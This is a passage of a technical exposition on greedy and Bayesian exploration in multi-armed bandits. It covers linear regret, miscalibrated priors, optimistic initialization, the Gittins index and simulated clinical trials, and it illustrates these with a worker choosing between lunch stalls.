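| Beta(4, 3) | Beta(1, 2) | 0.238 | 0.81 |
| pays 1 with probability 0.3, otherwise 0, the same every time | known to pay 0 | 0.300 | 0.30 |

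The second and third rows have the same bound but different exact probabilities. In the third row the agent has less information about the arm it is choosing, so that arm's mean moves further with each result and is more likely to fall below the other arm's.

In the last row the bound is exact, so no better bound can hold for all priors. One trial of the first arm settles which arm the agent uses. If the reward is 1, the agent keeps the first arm forever, and if it is 0, the two arms are tied and the agent moves to the second. The first arm's final lead is therefore either 1 or 0, which is the worst case allowed for in the proof. Even so, the agent loses nothing here, because the second arm is never better than the first.

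### From an untried arm to linear regret

An agent that never chooses an arm loses something only if that arm is better. For the loss to grow in proportion to time, the arm must be better by a definite margin with some fixed probability, and the theorem alone doesn't guarantee this. In their 2026 paper on exploration episodes, Banihashem and colleagues include the margin in their definition of failure, which requires that the agent choose the better arm at most N times and that this arm be better by at least a fixed amount c. When each agent makes one choice, the total loss over T rounds is then at least c·(T−N).

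For two independent arms, the earlier paper derives linear Bayesian regret from the theorem in three steps. It also assumes that arm 1's mean reward is exactly 1 with probability less than g/2. There is then a small α > 0 for which arm 1's mean reward is at least 1−2α with probability at most g/2.

With probability at least g, the agent never chooses arm 2. The probability that arm 1's mean reward is 1−2α or more is at most g/2. So with probability at least g/2, the agent always chooses arm 1, whose mean reward is less than 1−2α.

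If the arms are independent, being stuck on arm 1 gives no information about arm 2, because whether the agent ever leaves arm 1 depends only on arm 1's rewards. So arm 2's mean reward still exceeds 1−α with probability Pr[μ₂ > 1−α].

When both things happen, arm 2 is better by at least α, and the agent loses at least α in every round. Multiplying gives

Bayesian regret after T rounds ≥ T · α · (g/2) · Pr[μ₂ > 1−α].

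If arm 2 has some chance of being arbitrarily close to perfect, as it does under any Beta prior, the coefficient of T is a positive constant, so regret grows linearly with T.

The constant can be tiny. With Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 1), g is 1/6, and the largest α that meets the condition is about 0.0213. The bound is then 0.0213 × 1/12 × 0.0213, or about 0.00004 per round. The direct calculation gave 1/96, which is about 276 times larger. Most of the difference arises because the general proof counts only pairs in which stall B has a share above 0.979 and stall A has a share below 0.957, and it treats even those pairs as differing by only 0.021. The real losses come mostly from much less extreme pairs, such as a share of 0.7 for stall A and 0.9 for stall B.

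So "linear regret" describes how the loss grows but gives little information about its size. If the true rate were 0.00004, regret would not exceed √T until about 700 million rounds. At the rate of 1/96, it does so after about 9,200.

Without the condition on arm 1, the conclusion can be false. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 1 every time with probability 0.6 and 0 every time otherwise, while arm 2 has a uniform prior. The prior means are 0.6 and 0.5, so g = 0.1, and the agent starts with arm 1. If the reward is 1, the agent stays with arm 1 forever, which is optimal because no arm can do better. If the reward is 0, the agent switches to arm 2, which is also optimal. Only the first round can add regret, and it adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 on average. Total Bayesian regret is therefore 0.2 however many rounds the agent plays, even though it never tries arm 2 in 60% of cases.

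Here the probability that arm 1 is perfect is 0.6, far above the limit of g/2 = 0.05. An agent using the posterior-mean rule does well if it only ever sticks with the best arm. The condition excludes the simplest way for this to happen by limiting the probability that arm 1 is perfect.

Correlated arms need more care because arm 1's rewards may be evidence about arm 2. Banihashem and colleagues prove linear regret for two such arms if the joint prior has a density that stays above some positive number for every combination of mean rewards. This assumption, which *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* calls "full support", ensures that arm 2 might still be nearly perfect however arm 1 turns out. Banihashem and colleagues also cover the case in which arm 1 has only finitely many possible mean rewards. The condition on arm 1 is then the same as for independent arms, and arm 2's mean reward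 must have some chance of being close to 1 whichever value arm 1 has.

Without an assumption of this kind, never trying arm 2 may be harmless. For example, if the two mean rewards are known to add up to 1, arm 1's rewards also reveal arm 2's value. The density condition is sufficient but not necessary. The worker's prior doesn't meet it, since the density 2μ falls to zero at μ = 0, yet her regret is linear because her beliefs about the stalls are independent.

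### More than two arms

The argument extends to any number of arms almost without change. Let arm 1 have the highest prior mean, and let arm i be any arm with a lower one. Then the agent never chooses arm i with probability at least

(prior mean of arm 1) − (prior mean of arm i).

The proof uses only the difference between these two arms, arm 1's posterior mean minus arm i's. This difference is still a martingale, whichever arms the agent chooses. The agent can choose arm i only if its posterior mean is at least as high as every other arm's, including arm 1's, so the difference is zero or negative when it does. The optional stopping argument then gives the same result as before. With prior means of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, for example, the probability that the agent never tries the second arm is at least 0.1, and the probability that it never tries the third is at least 0.3.

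Suppose the worker has 100 stalls to choose from, one with a prior of Beta(2, 1) and 99 with uniform priors. Each of the 99 has a prior mean 1/6 below the favourite's, so she has at least a 1/6 chance of never visiting it. Adding these probabilities gives an expected total of at least 16.5 stalls she never visits. The exact calculation gives a worse result. Until she first leaves the favourite, her choices depend only on the lunches she has there, just as they did with two stalls, so with probability 1/2 she never visits any of the other 99.

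She also loses more in those cases than before. The favourite's average share is still 5/6, but the best of 99 stalls with uniform priors averages 0.99. The cases in which she never leaves the favourite now account for an average loss of about 0.078 good lunches a day, compared with 0.0104 when there was only one other stall.

The argument for linear regret is also the same for independent arms. Suppose arm i trails the leader by g. With probability at least g, the agent never chooses arm i, and whether this happens depends only on the other arms. If the probability that the best of those arms has a mean reward of 1 is less than g/2, then there is a fixed positive probability that the agent never chooses arm i, every other arm's mean is below 1 by a fixed margin, and arm i's mean is higher than all of theirs.

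There is also a version for groups. The probability that the agent never chooses any arm from a group S is at least

(highest prior mean outside S) − (expected value of the best mean reward inside S).

This time we take the arm outside S with the highest prior mean, and subtract the current expectation of the largest mean reward in S from that arm's posterior mean. When the agent chooses an arm from S, the chosen arm's posterior mean is at least as high as the outside arm's. The expected maximum over S is at least as high as the chosen arm's posterior mean, so the difference is again at most zero.

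The formula uses the expected maximum only for the arms in S. Using it for the arms outside S as well would make the bound stronger but false. Suppose arms 1 and 2 are independent, and each is equally likely to give a reward of 1 every time or 0 every time. Arm 3 is known to give 0.51. The expected maximum of the first two arms is 0.75, because at least one of them gives 1 in three cases out of four. That version of the formula would imply that the agent has a probability of at least 0.75 − 0.51 = 0.24 of never choosing arm 3. But the agent chooses arm 3 in every round, because 0.51 is higher than the expected reward of 0.50 from either of the other arms.

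The formula fails because the posterior-mean rule compares arms one at a time. An agent could collect the expected maximum of 0.75 only if it knew which of the two arms was the good one, which it could learn only by trying them. Two rounds would be enough to find out for certain. An agent who knew the answer would average 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.51 ≈ 0.88 per round, while the Bayesian-unbiased agent keeps earning 0.51.

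## When the agent's beliefs are wrong

The proof in the last section works only if the mean rewards are drawn from the agent's prior. But a worker who moves to a new town may bring a prior formed in a town with much worse food. From here on, we treat the true mean rewards as fixed and the prior as only the agent's opinion about them. The agent can still abandon the better arm for good, and we can now calculate that risk for a particular pair of arms instead of averaging over many pairs.

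Suppose one stall serves good lunches 70% of the time and another 60%. The worker has tried neither and has a uniform prior for both. She tosses a coin to choose her first lunch, and after that she breaks ties in favour of the stall she hasn't tried. She never eats at the better stall if three things happen:

- The coin sends her to the 60% stall, which has probability 1/2.
- Her first lunch there is good, which has probability 0.6. A bad one would lower the stall's posterior mean to 1/3 and send her to the other stall.
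- Bad lunches there never catch up with good ones. They make up a deficit of one with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, by the formula from the last section, so they never do with probability 1/3.

Those cases have probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.1. In them she loses 0.1 good lunches every day, so her regret is at least 0.1 × 0.1·T = 0.01·T.

If the worse stall's share of good lunches, μ₂, is above 1/2, the probability of never trying the better stall is μ₂ − 1/2, however good the better stall is.

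She can also fail after trying the better stall once. The coin sends her there first with probability 1/2, and with probability 0.3 she gets a bad lunch, which lowers that stall's posterior mean to 1/3. She then goes to the 60% stall and returns only if its mean also falls to 1/3. In about 54% of cases it never does, which adds about 8 percentage points to the probability of failure. In total, she has about an 18% chance of eating at the better stall at most once.

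### When both arms start with some data

Agents often have some observations of each arm before their first choice. In Banihashem and colleagues' model of online shopping, each product starts with N₀ reviews, perhaps from journalists, influencers or paid reviewers. One might expect a few dozen reviews to prevent the failure.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* gives the standard example of failure, which starts with one observation of each arm. If the better arm returns 0 and the other returns 1, the sample-mean rule never chooses the better arm again, because the other arm's average stays above 0. With mean rewards of 0.7 and 0.6, this happens with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. With N₀ observations per arm, the same argument requires all of the better arm's observations to be 0. For ten observations, the probability of that is about 6 in a million.

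The actual probability that the better arm is never chosen after ten observations of each arm is about 9%. This happens whenever the better arm's average starts lower than the other arm's average ever falls, even if the better arm doesn't score zero.

Banihashem and colleagues turn this into a general proof. Let μ₁ be the better arm's mean reward and μ₂ the worse arm's, with a gap of Δ = μ₁ − μ₂, and let q₁ < q₂ be two thresholds just below μ₂. Suppose the better arm's first N₀ samples average q₁ or less and the worse arm's average never falls below q₂. Then the agent never chooses the better arm, because that arm's average can't change until the agent tries it, and the worse arm's average is always higher. The two events depend on different arms' rewards, so they are independent and their probabilities multiply.

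An anti-concentration inequality gives a lower bound on the probability of a bad start, unlike the more familiar concentration inequalities, which give upper bounds on the probability that an average strays far from its mean. The probability that N₀ samples average at least x below their mean is at least about e^(−C·N₀·x²), where C is a constant. If x is around 1/√N₀, the exponent is roughly constant, so this bound doesn't shrink as N₀ grows.

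The probability that the worse arm's average holds up comes from a martingale. Let S be the arm's number of successes minus q₂ times its number of trials, so that S is negative exactly when the average is below q₂. There is a number u between 0 and 1 for which

μ₂ · u^(1−q₂) + (1−μ₂) · u^(−q₂) = 1.

This equation makes u^S a martingale, one that grows when the arm does badly. Ville's inequality says that a positive martingale starting at z ever reaches 1 with probability at most z. If the first trial is a success, u^S is then u^(1−q₂), so the probability that the average never falls below q₂ is at least

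μ₂ · (1 − u^(1−q₂)), which is at least μ₂ · (μ₂ − q₂).

With μ₂ = 0.6 and q₂ = 0.5, the first expression is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, the same product as in the worker's case.

Putting both thresholds within a small multiple of 1/√N₀ of μ₂ gives Banihashem and colleagues' Corollary 3.8. An agent using the sample-mean rule never chooses the better arm with probability at least of order

(1/√N₀) · e^(−C·N₀·Δ²),

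provided that both mean rewards stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. If the gap is below about 1/√N₀, the exponential factor is a constant and the bound is of order 1/√N₀. It falls only tenfold when the initial data grow a hundredfold, whereas the bound from the all-failures argument shrinks exponentially.

Even 1/√N₀ overstates how much initial data helps. The proof requires the worse arm's average to stay above q₂ from its first sample, but the agent doesn't start choosing until sample N₀. By then both averages are within about 1/√N₀ of the truth. In the normal approximation for large N₀, the worse arm's largest shortfall below its mean from then on has the same distribution as the absolute size of the better arm's starting error. If the gap between the arms is negligible, the agent therefore never chooses the better arm when that arm's starting error is negative (probability 1/2) and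 larger in size than the worse arm's largest shortfall (also 1/2). The probability of this is 1/4 however large N₀ is.

How much initial data is enough depends on the gap between the arms' mean rewards. With 100 samples of each arm, the probability of never choosing the better one is roughly 0.4% if the means are 0.7 and 0.6, but roughly 20% if they are 0.61 and 0.6. In the second case, the agent loses 0.01 per round if it never chooses the better arm, or 0.002 per round on average. Over a million rounds, the average loss adds up to 2,000, twice the worst-case benchmark of √T. According to Banihashem and colleagues, N₀ initial samples of each arm are enough to identify the better one reliably once the gap exceeds about √((log T)/N₀). For a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, that means about 900 samples of each arm, ignoring constants.

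### From sample means to posterior means

To extend the proof to posterior means, Banihashem and colleagues define a broader class of agents. An agent is η-confident if its index for each arm lies within √(η/n) of the mean of that arm's n samples. The sample-mean rule is the case η = 0, and a larger η allows the index to differ more from the sample mean in either direction.

The proof needs one change. The better arm's index may now exceed its average by up to √(η/N₀), and the worse arm's may fall below its average by up to the same amount, so q₁ and q₂ must be more than 2√(η/N₀) apart. The better arm's initial samples must therefore be worse than before, which multiplies the probability of failure by about e^(−C·η) (Theorem 3.2). As long as η doesn't grow with T, that probability stays above a positive constant and regret is linear.

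It remains to find η for a Bayesian agent. Take a Beta(a, b) prior and write M = a + b for its strength, the number of observations it is worth. After s successes in n trials,

|posterior mean − sample mean| = M/(M+n) · |a/M − s/n| ≤ M/(M+n).

The first factor is the weight that the agent still gives to its prior. The second is the distance between the prior mean and the sample mean, which can't exceed 1. To be η-confident, the agent needs M/(M+n) ≤ √(η/n), or

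η ≥ n·M²/(M+n)².

The right-hand side is largest at n = M, where it equals M/4. It is also at most M²/n, which is at most M²/N₀ because n is at least N₀. So η = min(M/4, M²/N₀) is always enough.

Banihashem and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 gives η as O(M/√N₀) instead. The formulas differ because of the last step of the proof in their Appendix C, which needs M/n ≤ √(η/n). This requires √η, not η, to be at least M/√N₀, so η must be at least M²/N₀. When the prior is weak (M below √N₀), M/√N₀ is larger than necessary, so the theorem still holds. For strong priors it can be too small. If M and N₀ are both 10,000 and the prior is badly wrong, η may have to be nearly 2,500, but M/√N₀ is only 100. Their main conclusion still holds, because η doesn't depend on T under either formula.

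The prior can be any Beta distribution, however far from the truth, and successive agents can hold different priors if the strengths of those priors share an upper limit. But Theorem 3.2 also requires N₀, the number of initial samples of each arm, to be at least 64η/c² + 1/c, where the mean rewards lie between c and 1 − c. With uniform priors (M = 2), mean rewards between 0.25 and 0.75, and η = M²/N₀, the theorem applies from 67 samples per arm.

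Theorem 3.11 covers smaller amounts of data, down to one sample per arm. Its proof uses a much cruder event, a long run of failures from the better arm and an equally long run of successes from the other. It also assumes that the agent treats the arms alike when neither has ever succeeded, which isn't true of someone with different priors for the two arms. The theorem guarantees only that the agent chooses the better arm a bounded number of times, with a probability that can be extremely small. For uniform priors and c = 0.25, the guaranteed probability is of the order of 0.25 to the power 1,032, which has more than 600 zeros after the decimal point. That is enough to prove linear regret, but it doesn't show how often agents fail. The worker, who had no initial data, failed about 18% of the time.

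### Beliefs that are too low

A Beta prior is equivalent to a record of past results, so a mistaken prior affects a Bayesian agent in the same way as unlucky initial data. Either can make the agent underrate an arm permanently, whereas further trials correct an overestimate.

If an agent with two arms permanently stops choosing the better one, its estimate of the worse arm converges to that arm's true mean reward, μ₂. So the better arm stays abandoned only if the agent's estimate of it is at or below μ₂.

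The worker's prior mean for the better stall was 0.5, below the worse stall's true share of 0.6, so she might never try the better stall. The table shows what happens if her prior mean for the better stall is even lower. She keeps her uniform prior for the 60% stall, so she always starts there.

| Prior mean for the 70% stall | Probability that she never tries it |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 45% |
| 0.3 | about 80% |
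| 0.2 | about 93% |

These figures are the same whether the prior mean of 0.3 comes from Beta(3, 7) or Beta(300, 700). A worker with a vague hunch that a stall is poor therefore avoids it just as much as a worker who is sure.

Rules that explore deliberately cope better with wrong beliefs that are weakly held, but they can still fail when the agent is confident and wrong. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example with Thompson sampling, in which some risky arms have a good chance of being excellent but the agent's prior puts that chance at only 1/T² for each arm. Over T rounds, the probability that the agent ever tries any of them is of order 1/T, so its average loss per round does not shrink to zero as T grows.

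*Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) tests an upper-confidence-bound algorithm that also uses 500 old observations of each arm. The true mean rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, and the algorithm allows for a difference of 0.05 between old and new data. When the better arm's old average is 0.49, this allowance raises it to 0.54, which is too low but still above the worse arm's true mean, and regret stays logarithmic. When the old average is 0.40, the adjusted figure is only 0.45, and the algorithm chooses the worse arm in almost every round. The result again depends on whether the better arm's estimate is above the worse arm's true mean. The old data does much less damage when it comes from an algorithm that chose arms to earn rewards, because that algorithm mostly avoided the arm that looked bad and so left few misleading observations.

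An agent that keeps collecting evidence can recover from a confident mistake, but doing so takes exploration. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) derives a minimum amount of exploration needed to overcome a prior that puts most of its probability on the wrong arm being the best. The result applies to algorithms whose chance of choosing an arm never falls as that arm becomes more likely to be the best. One can calculate the minimum before the first trial from the prior's weight, the gap between the arms and the confidence required.

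### Beliefs that are too high

A prior that is too high for every arm makes the agent test the arms, because whichever one it chooses will probably do worse than it expects. Suppose the worker's prior for both stalls is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 0.9. She would abandon the 70% stall for good only if its posterior mean fell to 0.6 or below. This requires the number of good lunches there to be at least 30 below 60% of her visits, and Ville's inequality limits the probability to about 5 in a trillion. With the weaker prior Beta(9, 1), a shortfall of three is enough, and the limit is about 7%.

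Strong optimism also has a drawback, because she has to unlearn it. Ignoring luck, the 60% stall's posterior mean takes about 200 visits to fall to 0.7, because (90 + 120)/(100 + 200) = 0.7. She misses about 20 good lunches over those visits. With a prior ten times as strong, she would miss about 200, but after that the loss practically stops.

An agent with a false prior can therefore earn more reward than one with a true prior. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, simulated the posterior-mean rule on between 5 and 400 arms whose mean rewards came from the uniform distribution. They note that an agent with the uniform prior, which is correct here, tends to stay with the first arm that succeeds, whether or not it is good. In simulations of 5,000 rounds, they then gave every arm a prior worth one observation and tried different prior means.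 With a mean of 0.5, the agent again committed too early. Raising the mean to 0.7 removed about half of the damage, and at 0.9 the problem disappeared.

With a prior mean of 0.9 and a strength of one, a single failure lowers an arm's posterior mean to 0.45 and a single success raises it to 0.95. The agent drops an arm that fails its first trial and moves on to a new one. This works when there are many other arms, but not for a worker with only two stalls. One bad lunch would lower her estimate for the 70% stall to 0.45, and she could then choose the 60% stall forever.

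An optimistic prior also gives no information about which arms are good. When Overman and Bayati ran the simulation for 50,000 rounds, the optimistic agent did worse than simpler rules for intermediate numbers of arms, because it kept trying one bad arm after another. Accurate priors for individual arms did far better. With 400 arms and 5,000 rounds, an agent whose prior mean for each arm equalled that arm's true mean reward had an average regret of only 9.8.

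In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the rewards its actions bring, the same device is called optimistic initialization. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling, 2014) defines it as starting the program's estimates above their likely true values. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) gives an example of what can happen when the estimates start too low. A program chooses between two actions, one that always gives a reward of 0.1 and one that always gives 1. Both estimates start at 0, and the program picks the action with the higher estimate, breaking ties at random. Half the time it starts with the action that gives 0.1. That action's estimate rises above 0, and the program never tries the other one. If both estimates had started at 2, the estimate for whichever action it tried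 first would have fallen below 2, and the program would then have tried the other.

A Bayesian agent's prior is supposed to reflect what it believes, but a designer can pick a starting value just to encourage exploration, without believing it. The designer still has to know roughly what rewards are possible, because a starting value is optimistic only relative to the rewards available. A starting estimate of 0.5 would make the worker explore in a town where the stalls' shares are 30% and 40%, but it can keep her at the worse stall in a town where they are 60% and 70%.

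## What planning ahead adds: the value of a trial and the Gittins index

An optimistic prior makes an agent explore by giving it false beliefs, but an agent with accurate beliefs can also explore if it counts what it might learn from a trial as part of the trial's value. It still updates by Bayes' rule and, after the same results, holds the same posterior as a Bayesian-unbiased agent. The two agents differ only in how many rounds ahead they look when they choose.

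### The value of one trial

The worker's usual stall serves good lunches 51% of the time, and she has a uniform prior for the new stall. If she has two lunches left before she changes jobs and follows the posterior-mean rule, she eats both at her usual stall and expects 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 good lunches.

If she tries the new stall first, she expects 0.5 from that lunch. Half the time it is good, her estimate rises to 2/3, and she goes back the next day. Otherwise her estimate falls to 1/3 and she returns to her usual stall. Her expected total is

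0.5 + ½ · ⅔ + ½ · 0.51 ≈ 1.088.

The trial lowers her expected number of good lunches by 0.01 on the first day and raises it by ½ × (⅔ − 0.51) ≈ 0.078 on the second. The second-day gain is the value of information, the expected improvement in her later choices, and the posterior-mean rule leaves it out.

If her usual stall's share is k, trying the new stall first gives 5/6 + k/2, and staying gives 2k. The two are equal at k = 5/9, so trying the new stall first is better when k is below about 0.556. Under the posterior-mean rule, she stops trying the new stall at k = 0.5.

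Information has value only if it could change a later choice. If her belief about the new stall were Beta(100, 100), even a good lunch there would leave her estimate below 0.51, so the trial would lower her chance of a good lunch that day by 0.01 with no later benefit.

The more lunches she has left, the more often she can use what she learns. The table gives the highest share her usual stall can have while a new stall with a uniform prior is still worth trying.

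| Lunches left | Break-even share for the usual stall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.591 |
| 5 | 0.636 |
| 40 | 0.811 |
| 80 | 0.856 |

*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives the figures for 40 and 80. With 80 lunches left, the worker should try the new stall even if her usual one serves good lunches 85% of the time. The experiment is usually short, because a single bad lunch lowers the break-even share to about 68% and she returns to her usual stall.

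### The Gittins index

The calculation is harder when the agent is unsure about every arm, because the value of trying one arm seems to depend on what the agent knows about the others. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found a version of the problem in which each arm can be valued separately.

In this version the game has no fixed end, but the agent discounts later rewards. It multiplies a reward i rounds from now by d^i, where d is a discount factor between 0 and 1. An agent with d = 0.99 behaves as if the game had a 1% chance of ending after every round. The weights 1 + d + d² + … add up to 1/(1−d), so the total weight equals that of 100 undiscounted rounds when d = 0.99 and four when d = 0.75.

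The Gittins index of an arm is a break-even point like those in the table. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* defines it through indifference: if the agent could choose only between this arm and an arm with a known mean reward, the index is the known reward at which it would not care which it took. An equivalent formula is

index = max over τ of E[r₀ + d·r₁ + … + d^(τ−1)·r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + d + … + d^(τ−1)],

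where r₀, r₁ and so on are the arm's successive rewards, and τ is the number of trials before the agent quits. The agent may decide when to quit in the light of its results, but it must make at least one trial. The fraction is the discounted reward per unit of discounted time, and the index is the highest value that any quitting plan can achieve.

One possible plan is to quit after a single trial, whatever happens. The fraction for that plan is the posterior mean, so the index can't be lower than the posterior mean. If d = 0, only the first reward counts, so the fraction is the same for every plan and the index equals the posterior mean. A Bayesian-unbiased agent is therefore a Gittins agent with d = 0.

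For a uniform prior and d = 0.75, the plan "quit at the first failure" comes close to the best value. The first j trials all succeed with probability 1/(j+1), so the expected discounted time is 1 + 0.75/2 + 0.75²/3 + … ≈ 1.848. The expected discounted reward is 1/2 + 0.75/3 + 0.75²/4 + … ≈ 1.131, and the ratio is 0.612. The best plan continues after a failure that follows two successes. It gives 0.6211, a value that *Gittens Index* (2019), a web page, reproduces from Gittins's 1979 table. For d = 0.99, Villar and colleagues give 0.8699.

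| Belief | Posterior mean (d = 0) | Index, d = 0.75 | Index, d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 1) | 0.667 | 0.747 | 0.910 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.621 | 0.870 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.500 | 0.576 | 0.784 |
| Beta(3, 3) | 0.500 | 0.555 | 0.731 |
| Beta(1, 2) | 0.333 | 0.426 | 0.701 |

Three of these beliefs have a mean of 0.5, and among them the index is lower for those based on more evidence. The agent can therefore prefer an arm it has less evidence about, even if that arm's mean is lower. At d = 0.99, Beta(2, 3) has a mean of 0.4 and an index of 0.673, while Beta(6, 6) has a mean of 0.5 and an index of 0.650. For normally distributed rewards, *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* proves that the index never falls when the prior variance rises.

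Suppose the worker uses the Gittins index with d = 0.99 in her first week, and each stall serves the same sequence of good and bad lunches as before. She starts at A again, has a good lunch and then a bad one, and A's index falls to 0.827. B's index is higher, at 0.870, so she tries B on day 3, a day earlier than under the posterior-mean rule. The lunch is bad, B's index drops to 0.701, and she spends days 4 and 5 at A.

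After day 5 her beliefs are the same as in the original story, but one more bad lunch at A would now send her back to B, because it would lower A's index from 0.770 to 0.695. In the original story, it would have taken five bad lunches in a row.

Gittins and D. M. Jones proved in 1974 that always choosing the arm with the highest index maximises expected total discounted reward. The theorem requires the agent to choose one arm per round and to update its belief about an arm only when it chooses that arm, which rules out correlated arms.

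Villar and colleagues list several proofs, and the one Richard Weber published in 1992 uses almost no algebra. In it, a casino charges a fee for each pull. An arm's index is the highest fee at which a player who can quit whenever she likes breaks even on average. When poor results push an arm's index below its fee, the casino cuts the fee to the new index to keep her playing, and it never raises a fee. No strategy can then make an expected profit, so a player's expected rewards can't exceed the fees she expects to pay. A player who always picks the highest index breaks even on average, because she never leaves an arm while its index is above its fee. She also pays the largest fees first, which maximizes their discounted total. So no other player can expect higher rewards.

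Using the Gittins index takes far less computation than planning for all the arms together. By Villar and colleagues' formula, planning for three arms over 100 rounds by working backwards from the end takes about 1.1 billion evaluations. Calculating an index takes about 4,900 for each candidate value of the known arm, however many arms there are. The tutorial *The Gittins Index* (2025) explains that this calculation still takes some care, because a Beta belief can pass through infinitely many states and never reaches a final one.

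The theorem no longer holds when the number of rounds is fixed and several arms are uncertain. Each arm still has a break-even value that depends on the number of rounds left, and choosing the arm with the highest value is usually close to optimal. In the last round, these values equal the posterior means, so an optimal planner chooses the arm with the highest posterior mean.

### Simulated clinical trials

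Villar and colleagues compared these rules in simulated clinical trials, where each arm is a treatment and each round is a patient. They called the posterior-mean rule "current belief". In the first experiment, a control treatment worked for 30% of patients and a new one for 50%. Each trial had 148 patients, enough for a trial with equal randomisation to detect the difference about 80% of the time. Every rule started with uniform priors, and they simulated each one 10,000 times. A second experiment had 423 patients and four treatments, three that worked for 30% of patients and one that worked for 50%.

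| Rule | Average successes, two treatments | Patients given the better one | Average successes, four treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 59.2 | 50% | 148.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 64.9 | 69% | 172.2 |
| Upper confidence bound | 66.0 | 72% | 171.7 |
| Posterior mean | 67.8 | 78% | 184.9 |
| Gittins index | 70.2 | 86% | 198.3 |
| Best treatment for everyone | 74.0 | 100% | 211.5 |

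The posterior-mean rule did better than two rules that explore on purpose. In trials this short, exploration loses many successes compared with the number it gains later, and the study used a cautious version of Thompson sampling that begins close to equal randomisation. But the posterior-mean rule's average combines trials that went very well with trials that went badly. The rule gave up on the better treatment in 17.3% of the two-treatment trials, compared with 0.35% for the Gittins index. With four treatments the figures were 26.9% and 0.5%, and the standard deviation of the number of successes was 36.8 under the posterior-mean rule and 13.7 under the Gittins index.

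When the posterior-mean rule gets stuck in the two-treatment trial, it loses 0.2 successes per patient. Because this happens in 17.3% of trials, the average loss is about 0.035 successes per patient, which explains most of the shortfall of 6.2 successes and would keep adding up in a longer trial. Planning matters less in a shorter trial. With 80 patients and four treatments with success rates of 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, the posterior-mean rule averaged 40.9 successes and the Gittins index averaged 41.6.

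An index adjusted for the exact number of patients left produced slightly more successes than the Gittins index in the two-treatment trial (70.7), even though it abandoned the better treatment more often, in 3.1% of trials. Near the end of a trial, a mistake affects few patients, so avoiding it isn't worth much.

This persuaded few doctors. In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, a statistician who wrote a 1971 dissertation on the subject recalls thinking that bandits were an ideal model for trials, but finding that clinical researchers strongly disagreed. As of 2015, Villar and colleagues knew of no real trial that had used an optimal bandit rule. One reason is that a trial should also produce evidence for treating patients outside it. The Gittins index gave only 19 of the 148 patients the control treatment on average, so a statistical test at the end detected the difference between the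 treatments 36% of the time, compared with 23% under the posterior-mean rule.

Villar and colleagues' remedy for trials with several new treatments was to reserve one patient in every K for the control, where K is the number of treatments, and to assign the rest by the Gittins index. In the four-treatment experiment, this design detected the better treatment 92.5% of the time and still produced 182 successes.

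### Why the best plan can settle on the worse arm

Following the Gittins index led to the wrong choice in very few of these trials, but no amount of extra time would bring that number to zero. An agent who maximises discounted reward can also abandon the best arm for good.

Economists found this while studying prices. A shop that doesn't know how demand depends on price can learn about a price only by charging it. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated each possible price as an arm, an analogy that *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* describes as often exact for a monopolist. Rothschild showed that a seller who follows the optimal policy may never discover which price is best. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a more general problem and found that the agent's beliefs always settle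 down, but that the optimal policy leads them to the truth only in some cases. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, traced incomplete learning to discounting in a general class of bandit problems where the Gittins index is optimal.

The worker's case shows why stopping can be sensible. Suppose her usual stall serves good lunches 75% of the time, she has a uniform prior for the new one, and her discount factor is 0.99. The new stall's index is 0.870, so she tries it. If the first lunch is bad, the index falls to 0.701, which is below 0.75, so she never goes back.

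She may be wrong to leave, because after one bad lunch the new stall still has a probability of 0.25² ≈ 6% of being the better one. But knowing its exact share of good lunches from tomorrow on would help her little. Her expected gain would be 0.25³/3 ≈ 0.0052 per lunch, or about 0.52 in total, with the discounted future worth 99 lunches. On a second visit she would give up an expected 0.75 − 0.33 ≈ 0.42 good lunches immediately and learn far less than the exact share. Even a good lunch would raise her estimate only to 0.5, so she would have to give up more on further visits before the new stall could overtake the old one.

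The Bayesian-unbiased worker with the 51% stall faces a very different trade-off. Knowing the new stall's exact share would be worth 0.12 good lunches a day to her. At the same discount factor, that adds up to about 11.9 good lunches, while a first visit would give up an expected 0.01. She doesn't try the new stall because she never compares the gain with the loss.

Both workers can end up with incomplete learning, but the probability and the average loss differ. A Bayesian-unbiased worker at the 75% stall never tries the new one, which is wrong in 25% of cases and loses 0.031 good lunches a day on average. The planner has about a 3% chance of leaving a better stall after a bad first lunch, which loses her 0.0026 good lunches a day on average. She will also sometimes leave a better stall after a longer trial.

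The general reason is that, as bad results accumulate, the expected reward given up by trying the arm again eventually exceeds the value of what the trial could reveal. The expected loss approaches the full difference between the two arms' estimated rewards. The value of the information shrinks towards zero because the arm becomes less and less likely to be the better one, and a fixed discount factor limits how much future reward the information could improve. Any arm that can fail has some chance of starting with a long enough run of failures for this to happen.

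The "Incomplete Learning Theorem" for independent arms concerns agents who discount future rewards. Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, describe it as saying that no policy is guaranteed to find the best arm, which is too strong, because a policy that keeps returning to every arm forever will find it. They also prove a version for normally distributed rewards, in which one arm's mean reward is known and the others all depend on a single unknown number. If the known arm could turn out to be the best, both the optimal policy and the posterior-mean rule have a positive probability of settling on it when another arm is better.

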